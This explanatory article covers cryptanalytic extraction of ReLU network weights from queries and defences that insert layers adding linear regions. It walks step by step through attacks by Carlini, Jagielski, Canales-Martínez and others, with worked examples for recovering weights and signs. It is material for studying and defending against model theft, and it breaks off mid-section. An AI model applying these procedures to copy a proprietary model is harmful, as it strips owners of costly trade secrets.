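# Protecting neural networks from weight extraction by inserting layers that add linear regions

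## What does a neural network reveal to someone who can only query it?

Weight extraction means computing a neural network's internal constants from its outputs for chosen inputs. Researchers also call it cryptanalytic extraction, because it resembles the way a code-breaker works out a secret key by feeding chosen messages to a cipher. A network built from ReLUs, a common kind of unit, divides its input space into regions with sharp borders. Extraction methods use these borders because their positions depend on the constants. One family of defences tries to obscure the original borders by inserting small layers that add others but change the predictions very little. Chabanne, Despiegel and Guiga proposed the best-known version, "parasitic" layers, in *A Protection against the Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2020).

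### Layers, weights and units

A neural network takes a list of numbers, such as the brightness of every pixel in an image, and returns one or more numbers, such as a score for each object the image might show. The input passes through a sequence of layers, each made of units (also called neurons). A unit multiplies each of its inputs by a constant, called a weight, then adds up the products and one further constant, called the bias. Training sets the weights and biases through a long automatic adjustment to example data.

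Stacking layers that only compute weighted sums would gain nothing, since a weighted sum of weighted sums is again a weighted sum. Each unit therefore passes its sum z through a nonlinear function such as the ReLU (rectified linear unit), max(0, z), which leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A unit is on when its sum is positive and off otherwise. In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020) write the network as two alternating steps. Layer j turns its input x into A<sub>j</sub>x + b<sub>j</sub>, where the matrix A<sub>j</sub> holds the weights and the vector b<sub>j</sub> the biases, and then the ReLU is applied to every entry, except in the last layer.

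In a fully connected layer, every unit takes every output of the previous layer. Image networks mostly use convolutional layers, in which each unit takes only a small window of the image and all units share the same weights, as if one small filter slid across the picture. A 5-by-5 filter on a 28-by-28 image has 25 weights and yields 576 outputs, whereas a fully connected layer of the same size would need 451,584. The difference matters little for the geometry. Carlini and colleagues note that a convolution can always be written as a matrix product, so a convolutional layer is a fully connected layer in which many weights are zero and many others are equal.

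Owners treat trained weights as intellectual property because they are expensive to produce. In *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019) cited a cost of 61,000 dollars per training run for a Google model with 340 million parameters, a small sum by today's standards. They added that finding a good architecture and training recipe often costs more than the final run, and the training data cost money too. Keeping weights secret also improves security. Someone with a spam filter's weights can easily compute messages that get past it, and someone with the weights of other models can sometimes reconstruct pieces of the training data, such as recognisable faces.

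Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* reports that attorneys see relatively few intellectual property protections for AI technology, and that companies have turned to trade-secret suits against competitors and former employees. Trade-secret protection lasts only while the information stays secret, so if outsiders can compute a network's weights by querying a public interface, its owner could lose both the legal claim and the commercial advantage.

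### A network small enough to draw

Take a network with two inputs, x and y, so that every possible input is a point on a sheet of paper. Its first layer has three units:

- unit A computes x,
- unit B computes y,
- unit C computes x + y − 1.

Unit A is on to the right of the vertical line x = 0 and off to the left of it. On the line, its sum is exactly zero, and a tiny change in the input can switch it on or off. An input where a unit's sum is zero is a critical point of that unit, and all of a unit's critical points form its critical surface. With two inputs the surface is a line, with three it is a plane, and with more it is a hyperplane, the flat equivalent in higher dimensions. The critical surfaces of B and C are the lines y = 0 and x + y = 1. The three lines enclose a triangle with corners at (0,0), (1,0) and (0,1), and extend past the corners to divide the sheet into seven pieces.

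Each piece is a linear region, or polytope, which is a part of the input space where no ReLU unit switches between on and off. Three units have eight possible on-off patterns, but the one with C on and both A and B off never occurs. If x and y are both at most zero, x + y cannot exceed 1. Within a region, each ReLU either always copies its sum or always returns zero, so the network reduces to one linear function plus a constant.

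A second layer has a single unit, D, which takes the outputs of A, B and C with weights 1, −1 and 1 and a bias of −1/2. The network returns D's output unchanged. D's weighted sum has a different formula in each of the seven regions.

| Region | A | B | C | D's weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| inside the triangle | on | on | off | x − y − 1/2 |
| beyond its sloping side | on | on | on | 2x − 3/2 |
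| below it | on | off | off | x − 1/2 |
| beyond the right-hand corner | on | off | on | 2x + y − 3/2 |
| to the left of it | off | on | off | −y − 1/2 |
| beyond the top corner | off | on | on | x − 3/2 |
| beyond the corner at (0,0) | off | off | off | −1/2 |

D's critical surface lies where this sum is zero. Below the triangle, it is the vertical line x = 1/2. Inside the triangle, it follows x − y = 1/2, rising at 45 degrees from (1/2, 0) to (3/4, 1/4). Beyond the sloping side, it is the vertical line x = 3/4. In the other four regions, the sum is never zero. The three pieces form one continuous line that bends first where it crosses B's line and then where it crosses C's.

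The bends come from the first layer switching. D's border is flat in the space of the outputs of A, B and C. Those outputs depend on x and y differently on each side of B's line, because B contributes nothing while it is off, so D's border bends at that line in the input plane. *Toric geometry of ReLU neural networks* (2025) defines a bent hyperplane as the set of all points that the earlier layers map onto a flat hyperplane. It also notes that the last layer adds no border of its own because it has no ReLU.

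Rolnick and Körding (2019), in *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks*, proved that this holds for practically all fully connected ReLU networks in which neighbouring regions have different linear functions. A unit's critical surface bends exactly where it crosses the surface of a unit in an earlier layer, so the borders between regions show how the network is arranged. When two surfaces cross, the one that bends belongs to the deeper unit, and if neither bends, the two units are in the same layer.

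The borders also reveal the weights. Below the triangle, D's sum changes by 1 per step in x and by 0 per step in y. Inside the triangle, the rates are 1 and −1. The difference, (0, −1), is B's pair of weights, (0, 1), multiplied by −1, the weight on the connection from B to D. At C's line, the rates go from (1, −1) to (2, 0), and the difference is C's pair of weights, (1, 1), multiplied by the connecting weight, 1. Rolnick and Körding's second theorem generalizes this. If the surfaces of every two connected units meet, the complete set of borders determines the architecture and the weights and biases of every hidden layer, apart from some harmless ambiguities described below.

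Someone who can only query the network can't see the borders directly, but can detect them from kinks in the output. If y is held at −1 while x increases from −1, the output of the example network stays at zero until x = 1/2, then rises at a rate of 1 until x = 2, and at a rate of 2 from there on. The two kinks are critical points of D and of C.

The output has no kink at x = 0, where A switches on, because D is off all along A's line and blocks A's effect there. The example has ten linear regions when counted by on-off patterns, since D's bent line splits three of the original seven. Someone querying the network can distinguish only five, because D is off in six of the ten and the function is zero throughout those six. A wider second layer would normally expose A's line too, because some other unit would be on there. Hanin and Rolnick (2019) showed in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly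 Few Activation Patterns* that, for generic weights, most regions with different on-off patterns have different linear functions.

The difference between the two ways of counting has caused confusion in the literature. *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman, 2025) identifies six definitions of a linear region in use, no two of them equivalent. Its example network, with two inputs and two hidden layers of three units, has seven regions if counted by on-off pattern, five if regions without area are excluded, and three if counted by function alone. Someone extracting weights through queries can detect the regions counted by function, whereas the count by on-off pattern describes the network's internals.

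### How many regions

For a single hidden layer there is an exact formula, provided that the hyperplanes are in general position. In two dimensions this means that no two lines are parallel and no three pass through one point. In d dimensions, as *Compelling ReLU Networks to Exhibit Exponentially Many Linear Regions at Initialization* (2023) spells out, every d hyperplanes meet in a single point, every d − 1 in a single line, and so on down. Weights drawn at random satisfy the condition almost surely. The number of regions that n hyperplanes cut out of d-dimensional space is then

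C(n,0) + C(n,1) + … + C(n,d),

where C(n,i) is the number of ways to choose i things out of n.

For d = 2, the formula can be derived by adding lines to a plane one at a time. A new line crosses each of the k existing lines once, and these crossings divide it into k + 1 stretches. Each stretch cuts one region in two, so the new line adds k + 1 regions. The plane starts as one region, so n lines give 1 + (1 + 2 + … + n) regions, which equals 1 + n + n(n − 1)/2. Three units give 1 + 3 + 3 = 7 regions, as in the example. Ten units give 1 + 10 + 45 = 56, and adding four more nearly doubles the count to 1 + 14 + 91 = 106.

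When a layer's n units don't outnumber its d inputs, every on-off pattern occurs and the layer has 2<sup>n</sup> linear regions. A layer of 32 units on a 784-pixel image has more than four billion. When the units far outnumber the inputs, the number of regions grows roughly like n<sup>d</sup>/d!.

Deeper layers need other bounds, because a bent surface can cross another surface more than once and so create more regions than a flat one. The maximum number of regions grows exponentially with depth, but real networks have far fewer. Hanin and Rolnick proved that the average number of regions in a randomly initialised network has an upper bound that does not depend on depth. Their heuristic estimate of this average is about N<sup>d</sup>/d! for N units in total and d input dimensions, roughly what a single layer of N units would give. They then trained networks on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten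 digits, and counted regions in flat two-dimensional slices through the input space. The counts began near N²/2, which is about 1,800 for three layers of 20 units, and changed little during training.

Counting the linear regions of a particular network exactly is usually infeasible. Stargalla and colleagues proved that the problem is #P-hard even with one hidden layer, so no algorithm can solve it in reasonable time unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false. This is not evidence that a network is hard to steal, because the proof concerns counting regions when all the weights are known, while a thief is trying to find the weights and doesn't need the count.

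### What no query can settle

Two kinds of change to the weights leave every output unchanged. One is to reorder the units of a layer along with their connections. Swapping A and C in the example changes the list of weights but not the function, and a layer of ten units has 3,628,800 orderings. The other is to rescale a unit and undo the rescaling in the next layer. Doubling C's incoming weights and bias, so that it computes 2x + 2y − 2, doubles its output. Halving the weight from C to D then keeps D's sum the same. This works because max(0, cz) = c·max(0, z) for every positive c.

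A unit's critical surface determines its weights and bias only up to a common factor. The weights and bias, known up to that factor, are called the unit's signature. A negative factor gives the same surface but switches the sides on which the unit is on and off. The size of the factor is a matter of convention, but someone who knows only the surface still has to find the factor's sign.

Deng, Shen and Xiong (2026) proved in *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* that reordering hidden units and positive rescaling are the only ways to change the weights without changing the network's outputs, at least among rules that are mathematically well-behaved and work for every setting of the weights. The theorem covers fully connected, convolutional and residual networks (in a residual network, some connections skip layers). Rescaling removes one degree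 of freedom per hidden unit. The example network has fifteen weights and biases and four hidden units, so queries can recover at most eleven independent numbers.

Some networks can have further weight changes that leave the output the same, which Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick (2023), in *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks*, call hidden symmetries. The simplest example is a unit that never switches on, since small changes to its weights have no effect. The example network has a less obvious one. Because A's line doesn't show in the output, shifting it slightly so that A computes x + 0.1, and lowering D's bias from −0.5 to −0.6, leaves the output the same for every input. In experiments with random weights, Grigsby and colleagues found that networks with hidden symmetries become more common as depth grows and rarer as the layers and the input widen together.

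Nobody can therefore recover the original list of weights from queries alone. For this reason, Jagielski and colleagues call exact extraction a strawman. They describe the most ambitious goal that makes sense as a functionally equivalent copy, a network that gives the same outputs as the original on every input. Keeping the exact weights hidden does little to protect the owner, since such a copy does everything the original does. Because computers round numbers, Carlini and colleagues use a looser definition, in which two networks are equivalent if their outputs differ by at most ε on all but a fraction δ of inputs.

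### Imitation, computation and copying

Stealing a network can mean three different things. The technically simplest is copying the weights file from a server, laptop or phone running the network. The copy includes any layers the owner has inserted and works just as well with them.

A thief can imitate a network through its public interface alone, by collecting its answers and training a new network to reproduce them. With language models this is called distillation, which companies also use legitimately to make smaller versions of their own models. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. By September 2026, three US government agencies were attributing large-scale campaigns to six China-based firms, with targets that also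 included GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). A month later, Anthropic reported early evidence in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) that new methods had cut the harvested data by around 90 to 99%.

An imitator ends up with a different network that behaves similarly on ordinary inputs. Jagielski and colleagues distinguish accuracy, which means giving the right answers on the task, from fidelity, which means giving the same answers as the victim, including its mistakes. Training on the victim's answers works well for accuracy but, they argue, falls short on fidelity. This training also does not use critical surfaces, so inserted layers that barely change the victim's predictions should barely hinder an imitator.

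Inserted layers are meant to stop an attacker from computing a network's weights. The attacker treats the outputs as equations with the weights as unknowns, and aims for a copy that agrees with the original everywhere. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, attacked a simpler model, logistic regression, which forms one weighted sum of d inputs and converts it into a probability. The conversion is reversible, so every answer gives one linear equation, and d + 1 answers are enough to find the d weights and the constant. They extracted one of their own models, a digit classifier, from Amazon's prediction service in 650 queries and 70 seconds. A ReLU network is linear within each of its regions, so d + 1 well-placed queries in one region give its linear function there. Piecing the many regions together into a set of weights, one layer at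 a time, takes more work.

Attackers can also get at the weights through side channels, which are physical or software traces of a computation, such as power use, electromagnetic emission or cache timing, that leak information about it. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) treats these attacks as a separate class. Chabanne and colleagues do not address them, because they consider protection against side channels a matter for the implementation, whereas protection against queries requires changing the network itself.

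### What the attacker can and cannot do

In the weight extraction setting, the attacker cannot read the network's file, see its intermediate results, or measure its timing or power use. They can send a very large number of queries and choose each one based on earlier answers. The inputs can be any list of numbers, including ones that don't resemble a real photograph.

Precision matters most because an attacker detects a kink, which is a change in slope, by comparing outputs at inputs that are very close together, and rounding can hide the change. Carlini and colleagues assume that the network computes with 64-bit numbers and returns its raw output rather than just the most likely class. They also assume that the attacker knows the architecture, an assumption Rolnick and Körding do not make. Carlini and colleagues regarded only the use of ReLU as fundamental and expected later work to relax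 their other assumptions.

Many services return less than this. Tramèr and colleagues tested a defense that withholds the probabilities and returns only the predicted class, which is now called hard-label access. Their attacks still produced copies that matched the original model on more than 99% of the input space for several types of model, but needed up to 100 times as many queries.

Even with full precision, not every network can be extracted. Jagielski and colleagues constructed networks with a single hidden layer of 3k units whose output is zero except on a tiny part of the input space. If each input can take p values, finding that part takes on the order of p<sup>k</sup> queries. With 8-bit pixels, where p is 256, a network of twelve units requires about four billion queries. These networks were built for a proof and compute nothing useful, and a network trained on real data is unlikely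 to resemble them. But because they exist, any efficient attack has to assume something about the network it targets, for instance that the critical surfaces are large enough for a search to find them.

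## How do attackers recover the weights from queries?

The procedure Carlini and colleagues published in 2020 recovers a ReLU network one layer at a time, starting with the layer next to the input. For each layer, the attacker looks for critical points, measures how the slope of the output changes there, and uses this change to compute the signature of the unit that switches. They then run another test to determine the signature's sign. Once the attacker has recovered a whole layer, they can compute its outputs for any input and attack the remaining layers in the same way, as a smaller network.

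### The forerunners

Most of the ideas came from three earlier papers. Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018), in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, studied services that explain a prediction by returning its gradient, the list of rates at which the output changes with each input. They proved that for a network with one hidden layer of h units, on the order of h log h such queries almost always yield a functionally equivalent copy, however many inputs the network has. Jagielski and colleagues then removed the need for explanations by estimating the gradients from ordinary outputs. They extracted digit classifiers with one hidden layer and 12,500 to 100,000 parameters, using about 150,000 to 1.2 million queries. Copies of the smaller networks classified all 10,000 test images the same way as the originals, and copies of the largest differed on about two.

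Both papers fix the architecture at one hidden layer, whereas Rolnick and Körding's algorithm infers the architecture. It fits a hyperplane to the surface around a critical point, then tests distant points on the same hyperplane. If those are also critical, the surface doesn't bend, so it belongs to a first-layer unit. Counting these surfaces gives the number of units in the first layer. For later layers, the algorithm follows each surface and measures its bends. In experiments, it recovered the first layer of networks with two, three and four layers, but recovered a second layer only in two-layer networks.

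### The formula for one hidden layer

A network with one hidden layer and a single output computes

f(x) = v<sub>1</sub>·max(0, w<sub>1</sub>·x + b<sub>1</sub>) + … + v<sub>h</sub>·max(0, w<sub>h</sub>·x + b<sub>h</sub>) + c,

where w<sub>j</sub> is the list of unit j's incoming weights, b<sub>j</sub> is its bias, v<sub>j</sub> is the weight on its connection to the output, and c is the output's own bias. Inside a linear region, a unit that is on contributes v<sub>j</sub>w<sub>j</sub> to the gradient, and a unit that is off contributes nothing. The gradient there is simply the sum of v<sub>j</sub>w<sub>j</sub> over the units that are on.

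Now suppose that only the critical surface of unit k lies between two neighbouring regions. Every other unit contributes the same amount on both sides, so subtracting one gradient from the other leaves

gradient with k on − gradient with k off = v<sub>k</sub>w<sub>k</sub>.

The jump in the gradient is the unit's weight vector multiplied by one unknown number. Dividing one entry of the jump by another cancels that number and gives the ratio of two weights. The bias follows from the critical point x*, where w<sub>k</sub>·x* + b<sub>k</sub> = 0.

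Many networks return several outputs. For these networks, Abad, Carlet and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Probes*, write the jump as a matrix, c·r<sup>T</sup>. For a first-layer unit, r is a multiple of the unit's weight vector, and c lists how strongly the unit acts on each output. Every row of the matrix is a multiple of r, so a network with ten outputs provides ten measurements of the same direction without extra queries.

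### An example with two inputs and two units

Suppose a network has inputs x and y and two hidden units, P and Q. Unit P computes 2x + y − 4 and unit Q computes x − 3y + 1. The network's output is three times P's output plus twice Q's output plus 5. The attacker knows the network has two hidden units but not its weights or biases.

The attacker first holds y at 0 and searches from x = −3 to x = 5. The output is 5 with a slope of 0 at the left end, and 35 with a slope of 8 at the right end. If there were only one kink in this range, the lines extended from both ends would meet at it, at x = 1.25 with an output of 5. A query there returns 9.5, so there must be more than one kink, and the attacker splits the range at x = 1. The lines for the left half meet at x = −1 with a predicted output of 5, and those for the right half meet at x = 2 with a predicted output of 11. Queries at both points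 return the predicted outputs.

This shortcut comes from Jagielski and colleagues. Repeated halving takes about one query per binary digit of the kink's position, while intersecting the two lines gives more than 20 digits with a handful of queries.

The check can fail. If the weight from Q to the output were −2 instead of 2, the lines from the two ends of the full stretch would meet at x = 3.5, where the predicted and true outputs would both be 5. The attacker would record a kink where there is none and miss the two real ones. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge this weakness but found such cases rare in practice.

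The attacker then measures the slope just before and just after each critical point, along x, along y, and along the diagonal where both increase together.

| Slope after minus slope before | At (2, 0) | At (−1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| along x | 8 − 2 = 6 | 2 − 0 = 2 |
| along y | −3 − (−6) = 3 | 0 − (−6) = 6 |
| along the diagonal | 5 − (−4) = 9 | 0 − (−4) = 4 |

At (2, 0), the differences 6 and 3 are three times P's weights, 2 and 1, as the formula predicts. At (−1, 0), the differences are 2 and 6, which are twice 1 and twice 3, although Q's second weight is −3. They don't show the minus sign because increasing x switches Q on, while increasing y switches it off. The difference along the diagonal shows whether a neuron's two weights have the same sign. For P it is the sum of the other two differences, 6 + 3, so the signs match, while for Q it is 6 − 2, so the signs are opposite.

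Setting each unit's first weight to 1 gives the weights (1, 1/2) for P and (1, −3) for Q. The critical points then give the biases, −2 for P and 1 for Q. The sign of each signature's factor is still unknown, so the attacker doesn't yet know on which side of its critical points each unit is active.

To find the sign of P's factor, attackers move away from (2, 0) in a direction that leaves Q's sum unchanged, three steps right for every step up. At (2.3, 0.1) the output is 13.1. In the opposite direction, at (1.7, −0.1), it is 11, the same as at (2, 0). P is therefore on at (2.3, 0.1) and off at (1.7, −0.1), so its factor is positive. The same test works for Q.

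The attacker can now compute both units' outputs and needs three more queries to find the output's bias and the two connecting weights. At (−3, 0) both units are off, so the answer, 5, is the bias. At (0, 0) only Q is on, with an output of 1, and the answer is 7, so Q's connecting weight is 2. At (4, 0) the copy of P outputs 2, the copy of Q outputs 5, and the answer is 27, so P's connecting weight in the copy is (27 − 5 − 10)/2 = 6. In the original it is 3, but the original P has weights twice as large as the copy's, so both networks compute the same function.

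### Deeper layers

The formula still holds in deeper networks at the critical points of first-layer units. As long as no other unit switches, the later layers multiply the unit's output by a constant, which cancels in the ratios. But a line through the input space now also crosses surfaces where units in later layers switch, and a kink does not show which layer caused it.

To identify the first layer's units, Carlini and colleagues run the calculation at every critical point as if it belonged to that layer. Each point gives a list of numbers, its signature. All the points on a first-layer unit's surface give the same signature because the surface is flat. A deeper unit's surface bends, so its points in different regions generally give different signatures. The attacker therefore assigns the signatures that appear more than once to the first layer. If a network has N units and the search hits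 all of them equally often, the attacker needs well over N log N critical points to have at least two for every unit.

The second layer is harder to recover because its inputs are the outputs of the first layer, which the attacker cannot control directly. Changing x or y usually changes several of them at once. The attacker therefore measures the jump along many random directions, uses the recovered first layer to compute how each direction changes that layer's outputs, and solves the resulting linear equations for the second layer's weights.

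At a typical point, about half of the first-layer units are off and output zero, so measurements there give only a partial signature, without the weights that multiply those units' outputs. Suppose a second-layer unit has the weights 2, −1, 4 and 3. One critical point, where the fourth first-layer unit is off, might give (2, −1, 4, ?). Another, where the first unit is off, might give (?, 3, −12, −9), on a different scale. The second and third entries are known in both lists and have the same ratio (−1 to 4 and 3 to −12), so the attacker assigns both lists to one unit, multiplies the second list by −1/3, and combines them to get (2, −1, 4, 3).

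Rounding makes these ratios inexact, so Carlini and colleagues link two lists when enough of their entries agree to within about 10<sup>−5</sup>, and treat each connected cluster as one unit. *A Divide-and-Conquer Strategy for Hard-Label Extraction of Deep Neural Networks* (2024) explains that this test is imperfect even without a defence, because it can also merge signatures from deeper layers. *Navigating the Deep* (2025) reports that the linear equations may not determine the weights of deeper layers, and that earlier work had recovered signatures only in networks of at most three layers.

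An attacker who needs more critical points of one unit can follow its surface. Starting from a known critical point, they move along the surface until it meets the surface of a unit in a recovered layer. They can calculate this meeting point without queries. The surface bends there, and a short search on the far side shows where it continues. Following a surface also helps identify points from the wrong layer, because a unit in a deeper layer usually has bends that the recovered layers don't predict.

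### Why signs were the expensive part

In the two-unit example, one direction changed P's sum and left Q's unchanged. Every first-layer unit has such a direction if the layer has no more units than inputs and its weight vectors are linearly independent. Units in later layers often don't. ReLUs that are off output zero and don't respond to small changes, so the attacker can often move a later layer's inputs in fewer independent directions than the layer has units. Canales-Martínez, Chavez-Saab and colleagues (2023) estimate in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* that the test remains usable in deeper layers only if each layer is about half as wide as the one before. Most networks of practical interest don't narrow this way, and many have a layer wider than its input.

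For these networks, Carlini and colleagues resorted to guessing the signs, which have 2<sup>n</sup> possible combinations in a layer of n units. For each combination, the attacker computes the layer's outputs at a set of critical points that all belong to one unit of the next layer. That unit's weighted sum is zero at every one of these points, so the outputs all satisfy a single linear equation if the signs are right, but almost never do if they are wrong.

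The attacker can reuse the same points for every guess, so the number of queries grows only linearly with the number of units, while the computation grows exponentially. Ten units have 1,024 combinations and 20 have about a million. A layer of 256 units has 2<sup>256</sup>, roughly 10<sup>77</sup>, too many for any computer to try. The attacker finishes one layer before starting on the next, so the work for separate layers adds up instead of multiplying, and the widest layer accounts for most of the total.

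Chabanne and colleagues described an attack that takes a linear number of queries and an exponential amount of work. They based their case for parasitic layers on that work, arguing that the inserted layers would increase it further because the attacker would have to separate the artificial surfaces from the original ones.

Three years later, Canales-Martínez and colleagues replaced the exponential guessing with a method that nudges the input so that one unit's sum changes much more than the others'. The output usually changes more on the side where that unit is on, and a majority vote over 200 critical points decides the sign. With this and two related methods, they found the signs of eight layers of 256 units in about half an hour on a 256-core computer, although they assumed the signatures were already known. Foerster, Mullins and colleagues then measured whole attacks in *Beyond Slow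 Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024) and found that recovering the signatures now takes most of the time.

### What the 2020 attack achieved

The procedure would return a perfect copy if computers did exact arithmetic, but they round, and the errors grow from layer to layer. Carlini and colleagues report that their basic measurements gave the first layer's weights to about one part in a million. By the second layer, the error had grown to about one part in ten thousand, which was too large to recover a third layer.

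To make the recovered weights more precise, the attacker uses the partly finished copy to estimate a unit's critical points, searches the victim network near each estimate for the true critical point, and refits the weights to the corrected points. This refinement reduced the relative error in a layer's weights from about 3 × 10<sup>−5</sup> to 3 × 10<sup>−11</sup> or less.

Their main results cover six small networks. Layer sizes run from the inputs to the single output.

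| Layer sizes | Weights | Queries | Bound on the output error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 784-32-1 | 25,120 | 600,000 | 6 × 10<sup>−9</sup> |
| 784-128-1 | 100,480 | 3,000,000 | 4 × 10<sup>−8</sup> |
| 10-10-10-1 | 210 | 66,000 | 4 × 10<sup>−12</sup> |
| 10-20-20-1 | 620 | 140,000 | 2 × 10<sup>−12</sup> |
| 40-20-10-10-1 | 1,110 | 230,000 | 9 × 10<sup>−8</sup> |
| 80-40-20-1 | 4,020 | 370,000 | 7 × 10<sup>−13</sup> |

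(Carlini and colleagues list 420 parameters for the 10-20-20-1 network, but its layer sizes give 620 weights.)

The new attack extracted the largest network, a digit classifier, in less than an hour with about 30 queries per weight. The 80-40-20-1 network took about 92 per weight. The method of Jagielski and colleagues needed fewer than half as many queries for the largest network, but the bound on its output error was about 34, so the copy can't serve as an exact replacement. The algorithm of Rolnick and Körding used about four million queries on the 10-10-10-1 network, compared with 66,000 for the new attack. It failed in all ten attempts on the 10-20-20-1 network.

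The results are weaker evidence about deployed networks than their precision suggests. The networks with more than one hidden layer had at most 4,020 weights, and Foerster and colleagues point out that these networks were trained on random data instead of a real task. No layer after the first had more than 20 units, which kept the search over signs short.

### What the attacker has to assume

Each step works only under certain conditions, and a defender can try to violate any of them. Later attacks have relaxed some of the conditions required in 2020. Attacks such as *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (2026) use only the predicted class. The 2020 method still fails on activation functions without sharp kinks, but *Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks* (2026) presents a different method for networks that use GELU,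 a smooth relative of the ReLU.

The attacker needs precise outputs, because measuring a slope means dividing a tiny change in the output by a tiny step. In the two-unit example, a step of one millionth to the right of (2, 0) raises the output from 11 to 11.000008. Near 11, neighbouring 64-bit numbers lie about 2 × 10<sup>−15</sup> apart, so the attacker gets the slope of 8 to about nine digits. Neighbouring 32-bit numbers lie about a millionth apart, so rounding the output can shift the measured slope by about half a unit. With 16-bit numbers the gap is 0.008, so the output doesn't change.

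According to *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026), these attacks are still limited to high precision, typically 64-bit, and to small or simple architectures. Abad and colleagues have begun to test lower precision, and found that using all the outputs together helped most at 32 bits. An attacker can also take longer steps to make the change in output larger, as long as no step crosses another unit's surface.

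**Isolated critical points.** The formula requires exactly one unit to switch between the two measurements. If two switch together, the jump is the sum of both contributions, as Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction*. The lines of P and Q cross at x = 11/7, y = 6/7. A step across that point that switches both units on produces the jump (6, 3) + (2, −6) = (8, −3), whose ratio matches neither unit's weights.

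Adding surfaces makes such collisions more likely, but for one hidden layer, the proof by Milli and colleagues suggests that an attacker needs only modestly more precision to compensate. Their upper bound on the chance that any two of h kinks on a random line lie closer together than ε is proportional to h²ε<sup>2/3</sup>. If the number of units doubles, the attacker can keep the bound the same by making ε eight times smaller, which takes three more bits of precision. This is usually possible with 64-bit numbers but may not be with 16-bit numbers.

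An attacker who knows the architecture, meaning the number of layers and the width of each one, can tell when a layer is complete and when to move on. If the owner secretly inserts layers, the attacker's information is wrong. Rolnick and Körding's algorithm doesn't need this information, but in practice it did not get past the second layer.

According to Chabanne and colleagues, the central element of all the attacks they review is that each unit has one surface. Grouping observations by unit depends on this, since all points of a unit must lead to the same signature. Grouping also requires different units to have different signatures, which Canales-Martínez and colleagues explicitly assume.

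The attacker must also find the surface. Random lines can miss one that is small or far away, and the copy then lacks the corresponding unit. The missing unit often makes little difference. Canales-Martínez and colleagues note that a unit that is almost always on or almost always off is nearly linear, so the next layer's weights can absorb it and the copy stays very close to the original.

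## How can inserted layers add linear regions and leave the predictions almost unchanged?

An attacker who can only send queries learns about a network from its outputs. If the owner inserts layers that leave every output unchanged, the network's function keeps the same slopes and kinks, and the extraction attack works as before. Inserted layers can therefore hinder weight extraction only if they change some outputs. The changes must be small enough to leave the predictions almost intact, but the new kinks must be sharp enough for the attacker to detect.

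### Layers that change nothing

Engineers already knew how to insert layers without changing a network's outputs. In *Net2Net*, Chen, Goodfellow and Shlens (2015) did this to enlarge a trained network without restarting its training. After a ReLU layer, they inserted a second layer in which each unit copies one output of the layer before it. The copied numbers are never negative, so the new ReLUs leave them unchanged. In a convolutional layer, a filter with a 1 at its centre and zeros everywhere else also copies the previous layer's outputs. *Towards a More Complete Theory of Function Preserving Transforms* (2024) points out that this method does not work with the older sigmoid and tanh activation functions.

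The enlarged network has more layers and units, but an attacker finds only the borders between the original's linear regions, and a copy of the original computes the same function as the enlarged network. Chen and colleagues' method for widening a layer would not help the owner either. It duplicates a unit and halves the outgoing weights of both copies, so both switch on or off at the same surface, and the slope changes there by the same amount as before.

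According to *On Functional Dimension and Persistent Pseudodimension* (2024), every bend in the function lies on some unit's critical surface, but a critical surface need not produce a bend, as unit A's line in the two-input example showed. Two units can also cancel each other's bends. For example, in *Identity Crisis*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2019) write x as ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) to carry negative numbers through a ReLU layer. Both units switch at x = 0, where the slope of the first term rises from 0 to 1 and the slope of the second, −ReLU(−x), falls from 1 to 0, so the total slope is 1 on both sides.

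Queries can't reveal weights that have no effect on the function, because those weights can take any value, as Gegenfurtner (2026) notes in *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks*. But a thief has no use for them. If the inserted layers affect the function, queries may reveal their weights along with the victim's. *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (Grillo and Montúfar, 2026) proves that every architecture whose input and hidden layers are at least two units wide has a whole range of weight settings that the function determines completely, apart from the order and scale of the units. A particular protected network may still lie outside that range and have hidden symmetries.

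### What "unchanged" can mean

In the strictest sense, a network is unchanged if it gives the same outputs on every possible input. In that case, no new border between linear regions is visible in its outputs.

A weaker requirement is that the outputs stay the same on realistic inputs, which are a tiny part of what an attacker can send. Zhang and colleagues trained several networks on 60,000 images of digits to return their input unchanged. All of them reproduced new digits well, but only the convolutional network came close on other patterns. A fully connected network of this kind, placed in front of a digit classifier, would barely affect its answers on digits but would change them on other inputs. An attacker who sends arbitrary inputs would encounter the extra borders between linear regions, but might avoid most of them by staying close to real digits.

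The owner may care only that the predicted class stays the same. If the two highest scores are 7 and 2, each can change by anything less than 2.5 without changing the predicted class, so the inserted layers can add many linear regions within that limit. Changing the scores helps only if the interface returns them. With hard-label access, layers that preserve the predicted class on every input change none of the answers, so an attacker can't distinguish them from layers that compute the exact identity.

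Chabanne and colleagues judged the predictions by their accuracy on a test set of digits, and that accuracy changed little in most of their experiments. Accuracy is a weaker standard than comparing each prediction, because a protected network can correct one mistake, make another and keep the same score.

### One input, one kink

Visibility and accuracy conflict even when the inserted function acts on a single number. Let u be the output of one ReLU unit in the victim, which is never negative, and let an inserted function h replace u with h(u) before the next layer. The table compares three choices of h.

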